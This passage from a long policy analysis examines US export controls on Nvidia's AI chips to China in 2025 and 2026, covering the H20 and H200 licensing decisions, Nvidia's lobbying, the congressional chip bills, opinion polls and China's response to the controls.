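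BIS turned the announcement into a regulation on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. The regulation, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moves certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The TPP limit is more than four times the 4,800 threshold in the 2022 and 2023 rules. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States already, so Nvidia can't design a new one to fit the limits.

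The exporter has to certify several things with each application:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders.
- Production for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.
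- An independent American laboratory will test the chips in the United States before they leave. It can test a sample from each batch.

The more favourable policy covers only exports from the United States. Shipments to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so every chip sold under the policy must go to the United States for testing before it goes to China. This route lets the government collect its money through a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States. A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, at least in form.

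| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Reversal announced | July 2025 | 8 December 2025 |
| Government's share | 15% of revenue | 25% tariff |
| Published legal basis for the share | None by late August 2025 | Import tariff |
| Licences | From August 2025 | About 10 buyers by May 2026 |
| First results | No sales by late August 2025 | Under 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026 |

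The H200 arrangement was much more carefully drafted than the H20 one, but it was no more open to outsiders. BIS issued the regulation as a final rule without asking for comments beforehand, whereas in 2022 it had at least invited them afterward.

### Why so few chips reached China

By mid-May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms, but not a single* reports that none had received any, because Beijing had told its technology companies to wait.

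If ten companies bought their full allowance under the licences, they would get 750,000 chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Together, those chips would provide nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026.

Actual sales were far below that. Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China in the quarter to 26 July, and they made up under 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). Sales rose the following quarter, and by 25 October Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Assuming a round $30,000 per H200, that is about 80,000 chips, or about a tenth of what the licences allowed. On 17 November Kress, who had become interim chief executive after a scandal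 forced Jensen Huang out, said without giving a reason that Nvidia was no longer shipping the chips to China.

Beijing held back partly because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so that the domestic industry would have customers. It reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of domestic chips under a "70:30" ratio, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a February memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The memo gives no further details of how the ratio worked. Chinese officials also worried about sabotage, and had already alleged that some H20s contained backdoors. The H200 passes through American territory on the way to China, which lets Washington collect its tariff, and Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* reports that officials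 feared hidden vulnerabilities in the chip because of this route.

Chinese companies wanted the chips more than their government did. In early November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) carried a Reuters report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $18 billion, several times what Nvidia had reported in H200 sales to China. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of them as sales, or the sources may have had the number wrong. Reuters also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each managed to get about 10,000 H200s.

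### Discretion at every step

None of this required Congress, because the 2018 act lets the executive decide whether a product needs a licence, how strictly to review applications, and whether to approve each one. The administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, approved licences to bring it back that summer, and changed the review policy for the H200 in January 2026. A change in review policy is the most visible of these steps, but it needs only a notice in the Federal Register. Individual approvals normally aren't published.

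Biden officials had used the same freedom to impose the controls in October 2022, and it let their successors undo them just as easily.

Trump had shown in his first term how he might use his power over export controls. In 2018 he dropped penalties on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, reportedly as a personal favour to Xi. Members of Congress tried to keep the penalties in place and failed.

The second administration also had fewer people who might have objected. In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, who ran technology policy at the NSC, after a meeting with the far-right activist Laura Loomer, and later closed Feith's directorate. The State Department shut its office for critical technology in July. According to The Wire China, BIS lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export policy and licences. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had limited access to his boss, Commerce Secretary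 Howard Lutnick. Three people familiar with the matter said the bureau had been sidelined and its staff had no part in drafting some major policies.

The loosening for Nvidia's products did not extend to all exports. With fewer staff, BIS processed licences so slowly that tens of thousands of applications piled up, which left Chinese companies without chips and tools. On 29 August 2025 the administration issued a rule requiring Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licences for equipment going to their Chinese fabs. It also put a similar restriction on TSMC.

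### Huang, the president and the defence bill

Jensen Huang had found a way to deal with Trump directly. Nvidia had lobbied poorly under Biden, when its representatives often told officials privately that supporters of the controls were dumb or uninformed, according to five people who spoke to The Wire China. Nvidia also denied that anyone was smuggling its chips. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, wrote a critical report on smuggling in March 2025, and within an hour Nvidia had asked to meet him. He came away thinking that only someone "totally uninformed" could believe the company.

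With Trump, Huang didn't have to persuade the specialists. At the August 2025 press conference, Trump called the H20 "an old chip" and "obsolete", which two analysts recognised as Nvidia's private talking points. Huang was not on the original list for Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, but Daily Sabah's *US reportedly clears sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to 10 Chinese firms* reports that Trump invited him and picked him up in Alaska on the way.

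Nvidia also won in Congress. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia opposed the act, while Amazon and Microsoft, which buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips, reportedly supported it. On 3 December, Huang met Trump and Republican senators in Washington. The final bill came out a few days later without the act, and Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December.

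The January regulation then adopted much of the bill's idea, since its certificates about American orders and factory capacity also put American customers first. But BIS can remove this priority from its own regulations without the vote in Congress that changing a law would require, so Nvidia would presumably rather negotiate with the agency.

Trade talks explain much of the timing, so the loosening can't all be attributed to Huang. In May 2025 Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China in retaliation for Chinese limits on rare-earth exports, then lifted the restriction in July after Beijing agreed to resume some of those exports. Washington also agreed to allow H20 sales to China again that month. The H200 decision followed the summit with Xi. A former official in the first Trump and Biden administrations said the White House wouldn't do much on export controls until Trump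 had most of what he wanted on trade.

Huang and the trade negotiators wanted the same thing, so the sequence of events can't show which of them mattered more. Trump gave way on ZTE without Nvidia's help, which suggests he might have loosened the controls anyway. But without Huang, it is harder to explain why the concession to China was Nvidia's second-best generation of chips, which Beijing did not seem eager to have.

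### The case for selling

The administration and its supporters had a better argument than the revenue share suggests.

Their main argument was that if Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, American technology remains the standard they depend on, and Huawei loses the income and experience it needs to improve. Kessler made the official version of this argument in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia claimed more bluntly that four years of broad controls had "enriched Huawei" and cost the American public billions in tax revenue. In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis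 News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Officials also said they were withholding the best chips. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in July 2025 that the highest-end semiconductors had to stay out of China but that Washington was "not necessarily cutting everything off". By January 2026 the H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's newest products, and American data centres were already retiring some of their H200s. Kessler argued that controls should change as technology does, and a fixed threshold does become stricter in practice every year as the chips above it become ordinary.

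They also doubted that the old policy could last. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export. If Chinese manufacturers were about to fill the gap anyway, the United States would lose the sales and gain little security. The January rule's conditions were meant to deal with the remaining risks by capping the quantity, protecting American buyers and identifying the users.

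Much of this is the Treasury's old argument against the 2022 rules. Biden rejected it, and Trump accepted a version of it.

### What critics answered

Critics thought the sales would relieve China's worst shortage. Liza Tobin, who worked on China policy at the NSC under Trump and Biden, told The Wire China that the H20 decision gave Beijing "a bridge" between its current constraints and its long-term goal of self-reliance. Sullivan called the H200 decision "nuts", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*.

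Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January rule would let Chinese buyers purchase just under one million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese fabs to make in 2026. Epoch AI's later figures for Huawei are higher, so "more than twice" is probably an overestimate. Still, a million H200s would have more total computing power than all the chips Huawei makes that year.

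They also doubted that Washington could enforce the conditions. Laboratory tests in the United States can confirm what a chip does but not who will use it after export. Buyers can move chips after import or use shell companies to hide their identity, and American inspectors have little power inside China. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that China's military is trying to get Nvidia chips.

Another objection came from Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden. Beijing had complained for years that Washington used security as an excuse to gain an economic advantage, and American officials had denied it. Axelrod worried that negotiating over the controls in trade talks made the complaint look true. Washington must also have found it awkward to ask the Dutch to give up ASML's sales for security reasons while it collected a quarter of the revenue from Nvidia's.

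The critics were strongest on whether chip sales would keep China dependent on American technology. In *Back to the Future*, Rhodium Group describes the H20 decision as an attempt to return to the situation before October 2022, and doubts that it could work now that Beijing is determined to do without American technology. China's behaviour in 2026 supports that doubt. The administration's plan depended on Chinese companies buying so many American chips that they would find it hard to stop, but Beijing controlled how many they bought. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reports that by January even Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200. Tang and Tran expected Beijing to let in only enough chips to relieve its bottlenecks, which is roughly what happened.

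But Beijing's refusal also meant that the harm critics predicted mostly didn't happen, since sales this small can't have helped Chinese AI much. A government that turns down a million good chips either expects its own industry to replace them soon or isn't treating AI as an all-out race. Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at Stanford, and Jon Rosenwasser, a former intelligence budget official, conclude in Lawfare, a national security website, that China isn't treating AI as an all-out race. It seems at least as likely that Beijing expects to replace the chips soon, since it was asking its companies to accept worse chips now to get better Chinese ones later.

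### Culpepper's theory, second attempt

Culpepper's theory fits the loosening of 2025 and 2026 better than it fits the October 2022 rules, when low salience should have helped Nvidia but didn't. By early 2026 Nvidia had recovered its licences for the H20, got permission to sell a much stronger chip, and seen Congress drop a bill it disliked.

The government's loss of expertise also fits Culpepper's account of deference to business. By August 2025 the government had lost many of the specialists who could judge chips without Nvidia's help, which made deference easier. The president was by then describing the H20 in what sounded like Nvidia's own words.

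Parts of the episode fit Culpepper's account of quiet politics less well. Business disagreed about the GAIN AI Act, so Nvidia's success there was a victory over other very large companies as much as over the state. Huang also won by persuading one man, not through the working groups and technical committees of Culpepper's case studies. That looks more like old-fashioned access than quiet politics. The new equipment rule of August 2025 is also hard to explain as simple deference to chip companies, because a deferential government would be unlikely to make operations harder for Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC while loosening other controls.

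In December 2024, before Trump took office, the economics writer Noah Smith argued in a Noahpinion blog post, *How we'll know if Trump is going to sell America out to*, that Trump could cancel the export controls whenever he liked without legislation. Smith predicted that "there probably wouldn't be a popular backlash" because the policy was "not really in the limelight". He also suggested that tariffs would protect Trump politically by making him look tough on China whatever he did about chips, and that Trump might trade the controls for Chinese concessions on metals.

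Most of that forecast held up until November 2026. Trump loosened the chip controls twice, at least partly in connection with trade talks, and the protests came mainly from former officials, think tanks and members of Congress. But the forecast was about cancelling the controls, and the equipment controls and the ban on Nvidia's best chips survived. Sales were also small, which gave voters little to be angry about. If a million H200s had arrived in China and a Chinese lab had used them to overtake OpenAI, the public might have paid more attention. It is also unclear whether people stayed quiet because they hadn't noticed or because they didn't mind.

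Smith returned to the forecast in Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working* (January 2026), where he credits criticism from "hawkish elites" with making the administration back off the H20. Nvidia's filing contradicts this, since the government granted licences in August 2025. The better explanation is that Beijing stopped the sales.

### The same power over American models

In June 2026 the administration used its discretion under export control law against an American developer. On 12 June, BIS ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that could have exposed the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The department reversed the order, and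 the models returned on 1 July.

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe the order against Anthropic as the first US use of export controls on an AI model rather than on chips. Biden's diffusion rule had covered model weights, but companies never had to comply with it. Ten days before the order against Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The power to stop Anthropic came from export control law, which required no separate framework for reviewing or licensing models.

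There was a reasonable case for acting fast. If the safeguards on a model that is very good at hacking had really failed, it would have been absurd to wait a month for public comments. Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that the instinct "deserves a fair hearing", but they object that customers abroad learned they could lose an American service overnight and will now look for alternatives. They point out that the Chinese lab Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the next day, advertising access without borders. Z.ai can't have built the model in a day, so the order can have affected only the timing and the advertising, though the advertising was probably effective.

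They also argue that a ban on foreign nationals locks most American labs' own engineers out of their best models. This overstates the effect, because their figures cover researchers who were born or trained abroad, many of whom are now American citizens. The order could still have seriously affected the labs' staff, because American export law can treat showing technology to a foreigner in California as an export.

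For those weeks, a company in London or Tokyo could not use Fable 5, while the US government allowed Alibaba to buy up to 75,000 H200s. The administration could defend each decision separately, since a model that can break into banks poses a different danger from a chip two years past its best. But neither decision required the agreement of anyone outside the executive branch. By early July the administration had extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

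## What changed when the controls became front-page news?

Members of both parties in Congress were trying to take some of this discretion away from the executive months before the scandal. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42-0 for a bill that would make companies track their most advanced chips after selling them. Republican senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version, the Chip Security Act. On 30 April Republican senator Jim Banks introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would limit what a president can let Nvidia sell to China. Its first co-sponsors were three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren, and two Republicans. The MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment also had backers in both parties.

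Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by mid-July lawmakers were moving all three bills into the annual defence bill. The defence bill then stalled for reasons unrelated to chips. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in protest at Trump's war in Iran. The House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, and Republicans there tied it to a contested bill on voter identification, according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*.

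Industry groups used the delay to lobby. On 3 September a coalition led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) notes that Anthropic was an exception among the big AI companies. The groups had some reason for hope, because the White House had backed Nvidia's successful campaign against the GAIN AI Act a year earlier.

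Democrats tried to draw more attention to the controls during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls". Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress should set the policy by law and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, should be "nowhere near the negotiating table". The White House replied that Biden had also let critical technology go to China, which was true of Nvidia's H800 and H20 chips. But the defence bill had to wait until after the elections.

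### Eleven days in November

American officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips.

As Culpepper would expect, some of what reporters published that month was about policy. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note on the controls by the research firm Rhodium Group, mentions reports that the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department also reportedly held up Megaspeed's addition to the Entity List for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others were pressing for it. If these press reports are accurate, this is the most direct example of quiet business influence in the history of the controls, though the pause may have had another cause.

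Huang resigned at the board's request. The board at first ruled out his return, then reinstated him unanimously on 23 November, after 11 days. The board had "received input from senior levels of the United States government", according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Trump told CNBC that he had "felt very strongly" that Huang "should come back".

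BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List the day Huang returned. If the listing really had been stalled for months, publicity is the obvious explanation for its appearing about two weeks after the leaks. The remote access rule of 19 November is harder to attribute to the scandal. Officials presumably needed more than a few days to write such a detailed rule, so the leaks probably affected its timing more than its contents.

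Congress remained hostile to Nvidia despite Trump's support for Huang. On 24 November Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described a growing bipartisan "eruption" against the company and a possible veto-proof majority for tighter controls. Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, said that even if his party lost interest under pressure from Trump, Warren and several Republican colleagues would "put the screws to these people". He called Warren "Chairman", a post she could now win as a result of the election.

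The same article cites a June New York Times report that China's military had been openly seeking Nvidia chips since 2019. That matters more to national security than an executive's private life does, but Huang came before the committee only because of the scandal.

### The hearing of 3 December

On 1 December Huang answered questions from House lawmakers behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. Two days later he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee.

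Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, opened by saying "our national security was jeopardized" and ordered Nvidia to preserve its records. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Warren said the main questions were "not about who Mr. Huang slept with". She wanted to know how he had put profit ahead of national security for years "and why our government let him do that".

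Nvidia had long denied that anyone was smuggling its chips, but Huang conceded to Scott that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer that would divert them. When Warren accused him of lying about diversion, he said he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

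Huang also said that until recently he had not seen clearly enough "Nvidia's place in geopolitics", which is surprising given that he had spent 18 months discussing China policy with the president. Banks said afterwards that this contradicted everything Huang had told senators in private.

The hearing did not establish what Megaspeed had done. Federal prosecutors have since alleged in an indictment that the company helped divert AI technology to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

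### Three bills inside a very large one

Scott agreed to attach the three bills to the defence bill before he opened the hearing. Scott's approval was the last the package needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Huang's answers at the hearing therefore can't have persuaded him, although the uproar that led to Huang's appearance may have.

House Republicans released the final text on 8 December. The US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes a water projects act and a forestry act. To reject the chip measures, members would have to vote against the whole bill. The bill would also ban Chinese vehicles until at least 2042, and the House planned a separate vote on that ban. Shepardson and Freifeld mention no separate vote on chips.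 So even at the height of public attention, Congress was due to decide chip policy as part of a bill that few people would read.

On 9 December, before the House had voted, the Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days.

### What the AI Overwatch Act would require

The AI Overwatch Act would require a licence for each export of advanced AI chips to China, Iran, Russia, North Korea, Cuba and other "countries of concern", with no blanket approvals. For 18 months, it would also ban companies from selling those countries chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which came after the H200. Chris McGuire, who helped design the 2022 rules, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

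Most of the act is already policy. The administration doesn't allow Blackwell sales to China, and BIS has required licences for large overseas rentals since November. But under the act, a president would need Congress's agreement to drop the Blackwell ban in a trade negotiation. In August 2025 Trump said he might approve a cut-down B300, which is a Blackwell chip. The act would require him to get Congress's agreement if the cut-down version were still good enough to fall under the ban.

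The ban would end around June 2028 if Trump signed the bill in December 2026, and he would regain his old discretion for about his last seven months in office. The ban also does not cover the H200, so the biggest loosening of 2026 would remain in place.

Industry groups say the bills would stifle innovation and hand the lead in AI to foreign competitors. That is a weak objection to the Blackwell ban, because Nvidia isn't selling those chips to China now and would lose only the chance to be allowed to later. A better objection is that a law is harder to update. BIS can decide that last year's best chip has become ordinary, as it did with the H200, while Congress would have to pass an amendment. The 18-month limit partly addresses this problem.

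People who want tighter controls can object that the package doesn't go far enough, because the defence bill covers smuggling and remote access but not the H200 licences. Rhodium Group estimates that if Washington enforced its controls on smuggling and remote access and also cancelled the licences, the United States would have 12 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027, compared with six times otherwise. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle, in which fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives keep Trump from committing to either approach.

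### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require a way to check the location of advanced chips. Exporters would also have to notify the government when they learned that a product had been diverted from its intended destination or tampered with.

The industry's September letter argued that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control over American technology" would make foreign customers stop trusting American products. This concern has some merit. Chinese officials have already alleged that H20s contain backdoors, and a US law requiring tracking would make such claims more credible in countries that haven't yet chosen a supplier.

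But Nvidia has itself weakened the argument. At the hearing Huang promoted Fleet Intelligence, a system Nvidia has developed to help locate its chips and detect smuggling. A tool a company offers is legally different from one Washington requires, but a suspicious customer in Jakarta may not care much, since Washington could demand the data from Nvidia either way.

The duty to notify might prove as useful as the tracking. If Nvidia had been required to report its suspicions when it stopped supplying Megaspeed, and BIS had passed on a warning, the suppliers that reportedly kept selling might have stopped too. That assumes BIS would have acted on the report, which the story of the stalled listing makes less certain.

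### What voters think

Banks told a defence forum on 5 December that "over 60 per cent of Americans" opposed sending the highest-end chips to China. He was citing the Reagan Foundation's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026). But only 57% of respondents wanted the government to "strictly limit" sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China, and 36% did not, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The figure above 60% came from a separate question about what semiconductor trade policy should prioritise. On that question, 64% chose preventing a Chinese military advantage in advanced AI, and 24% chose letting American firms sell their technology abroad.

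Two earlier polls asked similar questions. Anderson, Shaw and Classen (2025) interviewed 2,507 adults for the previous year's Reagan *National Defense Survey*. The AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter AI regulation, polled 1,023 likely voters online on 18 June 2026.

| Question | Reagan survey, Oct–Nov 2025 | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Reagan survey, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security or sales first? | 55% to 36% | 64% to 25% | 64% to 24% |
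| Strictly limit sales of the best AI chips to China? | 65% in favour | – | 57% to 36% |
| Support the MATCH Act? | – | 63% to 14% | – |

On the two Reagan questions, support for putting security first rose nine points over the year, while support for strict limits fell eight. If the 2026 sample was about as large as the 2025 one, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than four points. One possible reason for the split is that Americans were warming to China in general. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) found that more than half supported cooperation and engagement. People may have become less supportive of restrictions without becoming more supportive of Nvidia's sales. American Compass, a conservative think tank, found that 58% of Democrats and 68% of Generation Z wanted to encourage Chinese investment in the United States,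 but that opposition to exporting advanced AI chips was widespread.

The wording of poll questions also affects the answers. AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) gave respondents a choice between restricting advanced chip sales "when national security requires it" and maximising exports. Few people will say they want to sell something when national security requires otherwise. For the MATCH Act, the pollsters told respondents that companies in allied nations "would have to follow the same rules" that American companies followed on selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China. That description makes the bill sound like a matter of fairness and omits the dispute with the Dutch. Even so, 23% of respondents, and 30% of independents, were not sure, according to AI Policy Institute's *Toplines AIPI National Export Controls*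 (2026).

The polls can't isolate the effect of the scandal. The Reagan Foundation ran its poll in the days after the midterms, just as the story was breaking. But its result of 64% to 24% is almost identical to the AI Policy Institute's from June, which suggests that the scandal did not create the majority for putting security first. None of these questions measured salience either, so people who said that chip sales to China should stop may rarely think about the subject.

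Events in 2025 show that majority support has little influence on policy when few people are paying attention. About two-thirds of Americans favoured strict limits that November, but within weeks Congress had dropped the GAIN AI Act and Trump had approved sales of the H200.

### Were the votes already there?

Most of them probably were. A committee rarely votes 42-0 for something its members privately oppose. By September, Republican leaders had agreed to put the bills in a large amendment to the Senate's defence bill, which was being held up by fights over Iran and voter identification. The Business Times notes that the bills had been in preparation for months. On this view, Congress would have passed the package in December even if nobody had heard of Alice Huang.

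The GAIN AI Act is the main reason for doubt. It was also in the Senate's version of a defence bill, and its opponents only had to persuade a few leaders to leave it out of the final text, not defeat it in a vote. The three bills of 2026 had to get through the same stage, with the same president in office and the same company objecting. This time, leaders who removed the measures would have had to explain why in the same month that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was answering senators' questions about smuggling. The Business Times credits the new criticism of Huang with getting lawmakers to back the package.

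The election is a third explanation, and it is hard to separate from the scandal because the two came within a week of each other. Rhodium Group reports that Democratic leaders saw the result partly as a rebuke to an overly powerful technology lobby. Republicans who wanted a moderate law also had reason to settle before Warren could write a tougher one in the new Congress. Both points would have applied without the scandal.

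Most plausibly, a majority existed by the summer, and the scandal and the election together protected it at the stage where the GAIN AI Act had failed. Public attention seems to have affected the details much less. The final text softened the MATCH Act and left the H200 alone, which suited companies whose reputations had supposedly suffered.

The common worry that angry legislators write bad laws after a scandal also applies less to these bills, because specialists in Congress had drafted them months earlier. The industry and the Dutch government had already told the specialists what was wrong with the texts.

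### Putting the limits into law

The larger risk is that Congress writes a technical limit into law and can't correct it in time. BIS took a year to close the A800 gap, even though it could do so by issuing a rule. If the 2022 thresholds had been in a statute, officials would have had to attach the correction to a bill. The chip measures of 2026 waited months behind a war, an election and a dispute over voter identification, and a correction could easily wait as long.

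If Congress set a chip limit too loosely, BIS could normally add stricter controls of its own under the 2018 act, for example to restrict a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limit. It could not relax a limit that turned out to be too strict. Supporters of the bills would probably accept that, since they fear another H200 decision more than excessive caution. A mistake could do more harm with chipmaking equipment, because a badly drawn limit would also bind ASML and Tokyo Electron, and the allied governments would have no vote on correcting it.

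Congress has less control over enforcement. Even with all three bills in force, the Commerce Department would decide when to investigate a buyer and when to put one on the Entity List. Officials reportedly delayed those decisions in Megaspeed's case.

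## Did quiet design avoid provoking a race with China?

American voters heard little about the chip controls until November 2026, but by then the Chinese government had been responding to them for four years. This weakens one argument for quiet rule-making, that a loud policy on AI chips would have alerted China to how valuable advanced AI might become.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, calls this worry an attention hazard, the risk that comes from "the mere drawing of attention" to a potent idea, even one that is already public. An adversary could try many things and doesn't know which will work, so anyone who points out the promising ones shortens its search. Chinese planners already knew about AI in 2022, but seeing how much the United States worried about it might have persuaded them to give it priority over submarines or biotechnology.

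Bostrom also points out that clumsy attempts to hide an idea often backfire, because an adversary that notices them may conclude that the idea is worth having. An export ban has much the same problem, because even a dully worded ban shows that a country will give up billions of dollars in sales to keep a product away from its rival.

### Who was supposed not to notice?

The rules' low profile in the United States could not hide them from the Chinese government, their target. BIS released them on a Friday, and Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning condemned them the next day, according to AP's *China lashes out at latest U.S. export controls on chips* (2022).

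Chinese specialists have continued to study the controls closely. Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang (2025), in *Semiconductors*, review their Chinese-language writing. Two scholars, one of them at a think tank under China's Ministry of State Security, compared the controls with American pressure on Japan's chip industry in the 1980s. They noted that American chipmakers had lobbied for the earlier measures, while this time the US government was overriding its own companies. This describes the October 2022 controls fairly well, and few American voters could have explained them that way.

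Secrecy before the release did bring the ordinary benefit of surprise, but that ended on 7 October.

A better argument for quiet concerns attention in Washington. In *How major governments can help with the most important century*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation that funded CSET's start, distinguishes two ways of thinking about AI. In the "competition frame", what matters most is developing powerful AI before other countries do. In the "caution frame", AI could endanger everyone at once, so countries should consider slowing down and cooperating. Karnofsky worries that governments lean much too far towards competition. If he is right, making AI a big public issue could push American politicians to race, whatever China does. An obscure regulation commits politicians to very little, but a president who has promised voters to beat China will find it hard to slow down later.

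In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that talk of a race is itself risky, in addition to any actual race, because it could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

The Biden administration was too inconsistent to properly test whether quiet design avoids provoking a race with China. It wrote a dry rule about weapons and supercomputers, but Sullivan had already given a speech about keeping the largest possible lead, and anyone in Beijing could read the two together.

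### How China responded

A country can retaliate against the United States for the controls without pursuing AI any harder, and only pursuing AI harder would be an attention hazard. China also had plans that predate the controls, so each of its responses needs to be checked against those plans.

China's official statements were clearly responses to the rules. Mao accused the United States of abusing export controls to keep its "sci-tech hegemony" and predicted that the measures would backfire. The commerce ministry followed on the Monday, according to Asia News Network's *China strongly rebukes US' chip export controls* (2022), and officials and experts told China Daily, a state newspaper, that the rules were part of a "systematic push to contain China's rise in technology". In December 2022 China filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization. The US Trade Representative's page on the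 case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, still lists it as pending. China gave up little by responding in these ways. The complaints were about companies, supply chains and trade law, and they don't show that Beijing drew any new conclusion about AI.

State funding for chips is harder to interpret. China has set up three national chip investment funds, known as Big Funds, five years apart. Fortune (2024) reports the amounts.

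| Year | Raised (billion yuan) | Increase | Recent US action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 138.7 | – | Nothing comparable |
| 2019 | 204.1 | 47% | Bans on sales to ZTE (2018) and Huawei (2019) |
| 2024 | 344 | 69% | The 2022 and 2023 chip rules |

If the third fund had been 47% larger than the second, as the second was than the first, it would have raised about 300 billion yuan. By this crude comparison, the 2022 and 2023 rules could account for about 44 billion yuan, or $6 billion. Three funds are far too few to establish a trend, and the second may have been partly a reaction to the ZTE ban. Still, most of the money seems to continue an old policy. The 2014 guideline that proposed the first fund already aimed for chips at the 16- to 14-nanometre generation, according to Tiffert, a historian of China. In 2022, BIS set its threshold for advanced logic chips at the same generation.

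CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* traces the goal of self-sufficiency further back, to a 2006 science plan. By 2015 China had an official roadmap with a 2030 deadline for making its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The study identifies the ZTE ban of April 2018 as the turning point. Xi Jinping used the ban to justify a push for self-reliance, and Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, said that however advanced China's mobile payments were, the country couldn't compete without its own chips and operating systems. So if American policy drew China's attention to chips, it had mostly done so four years before the October 2022 rules.

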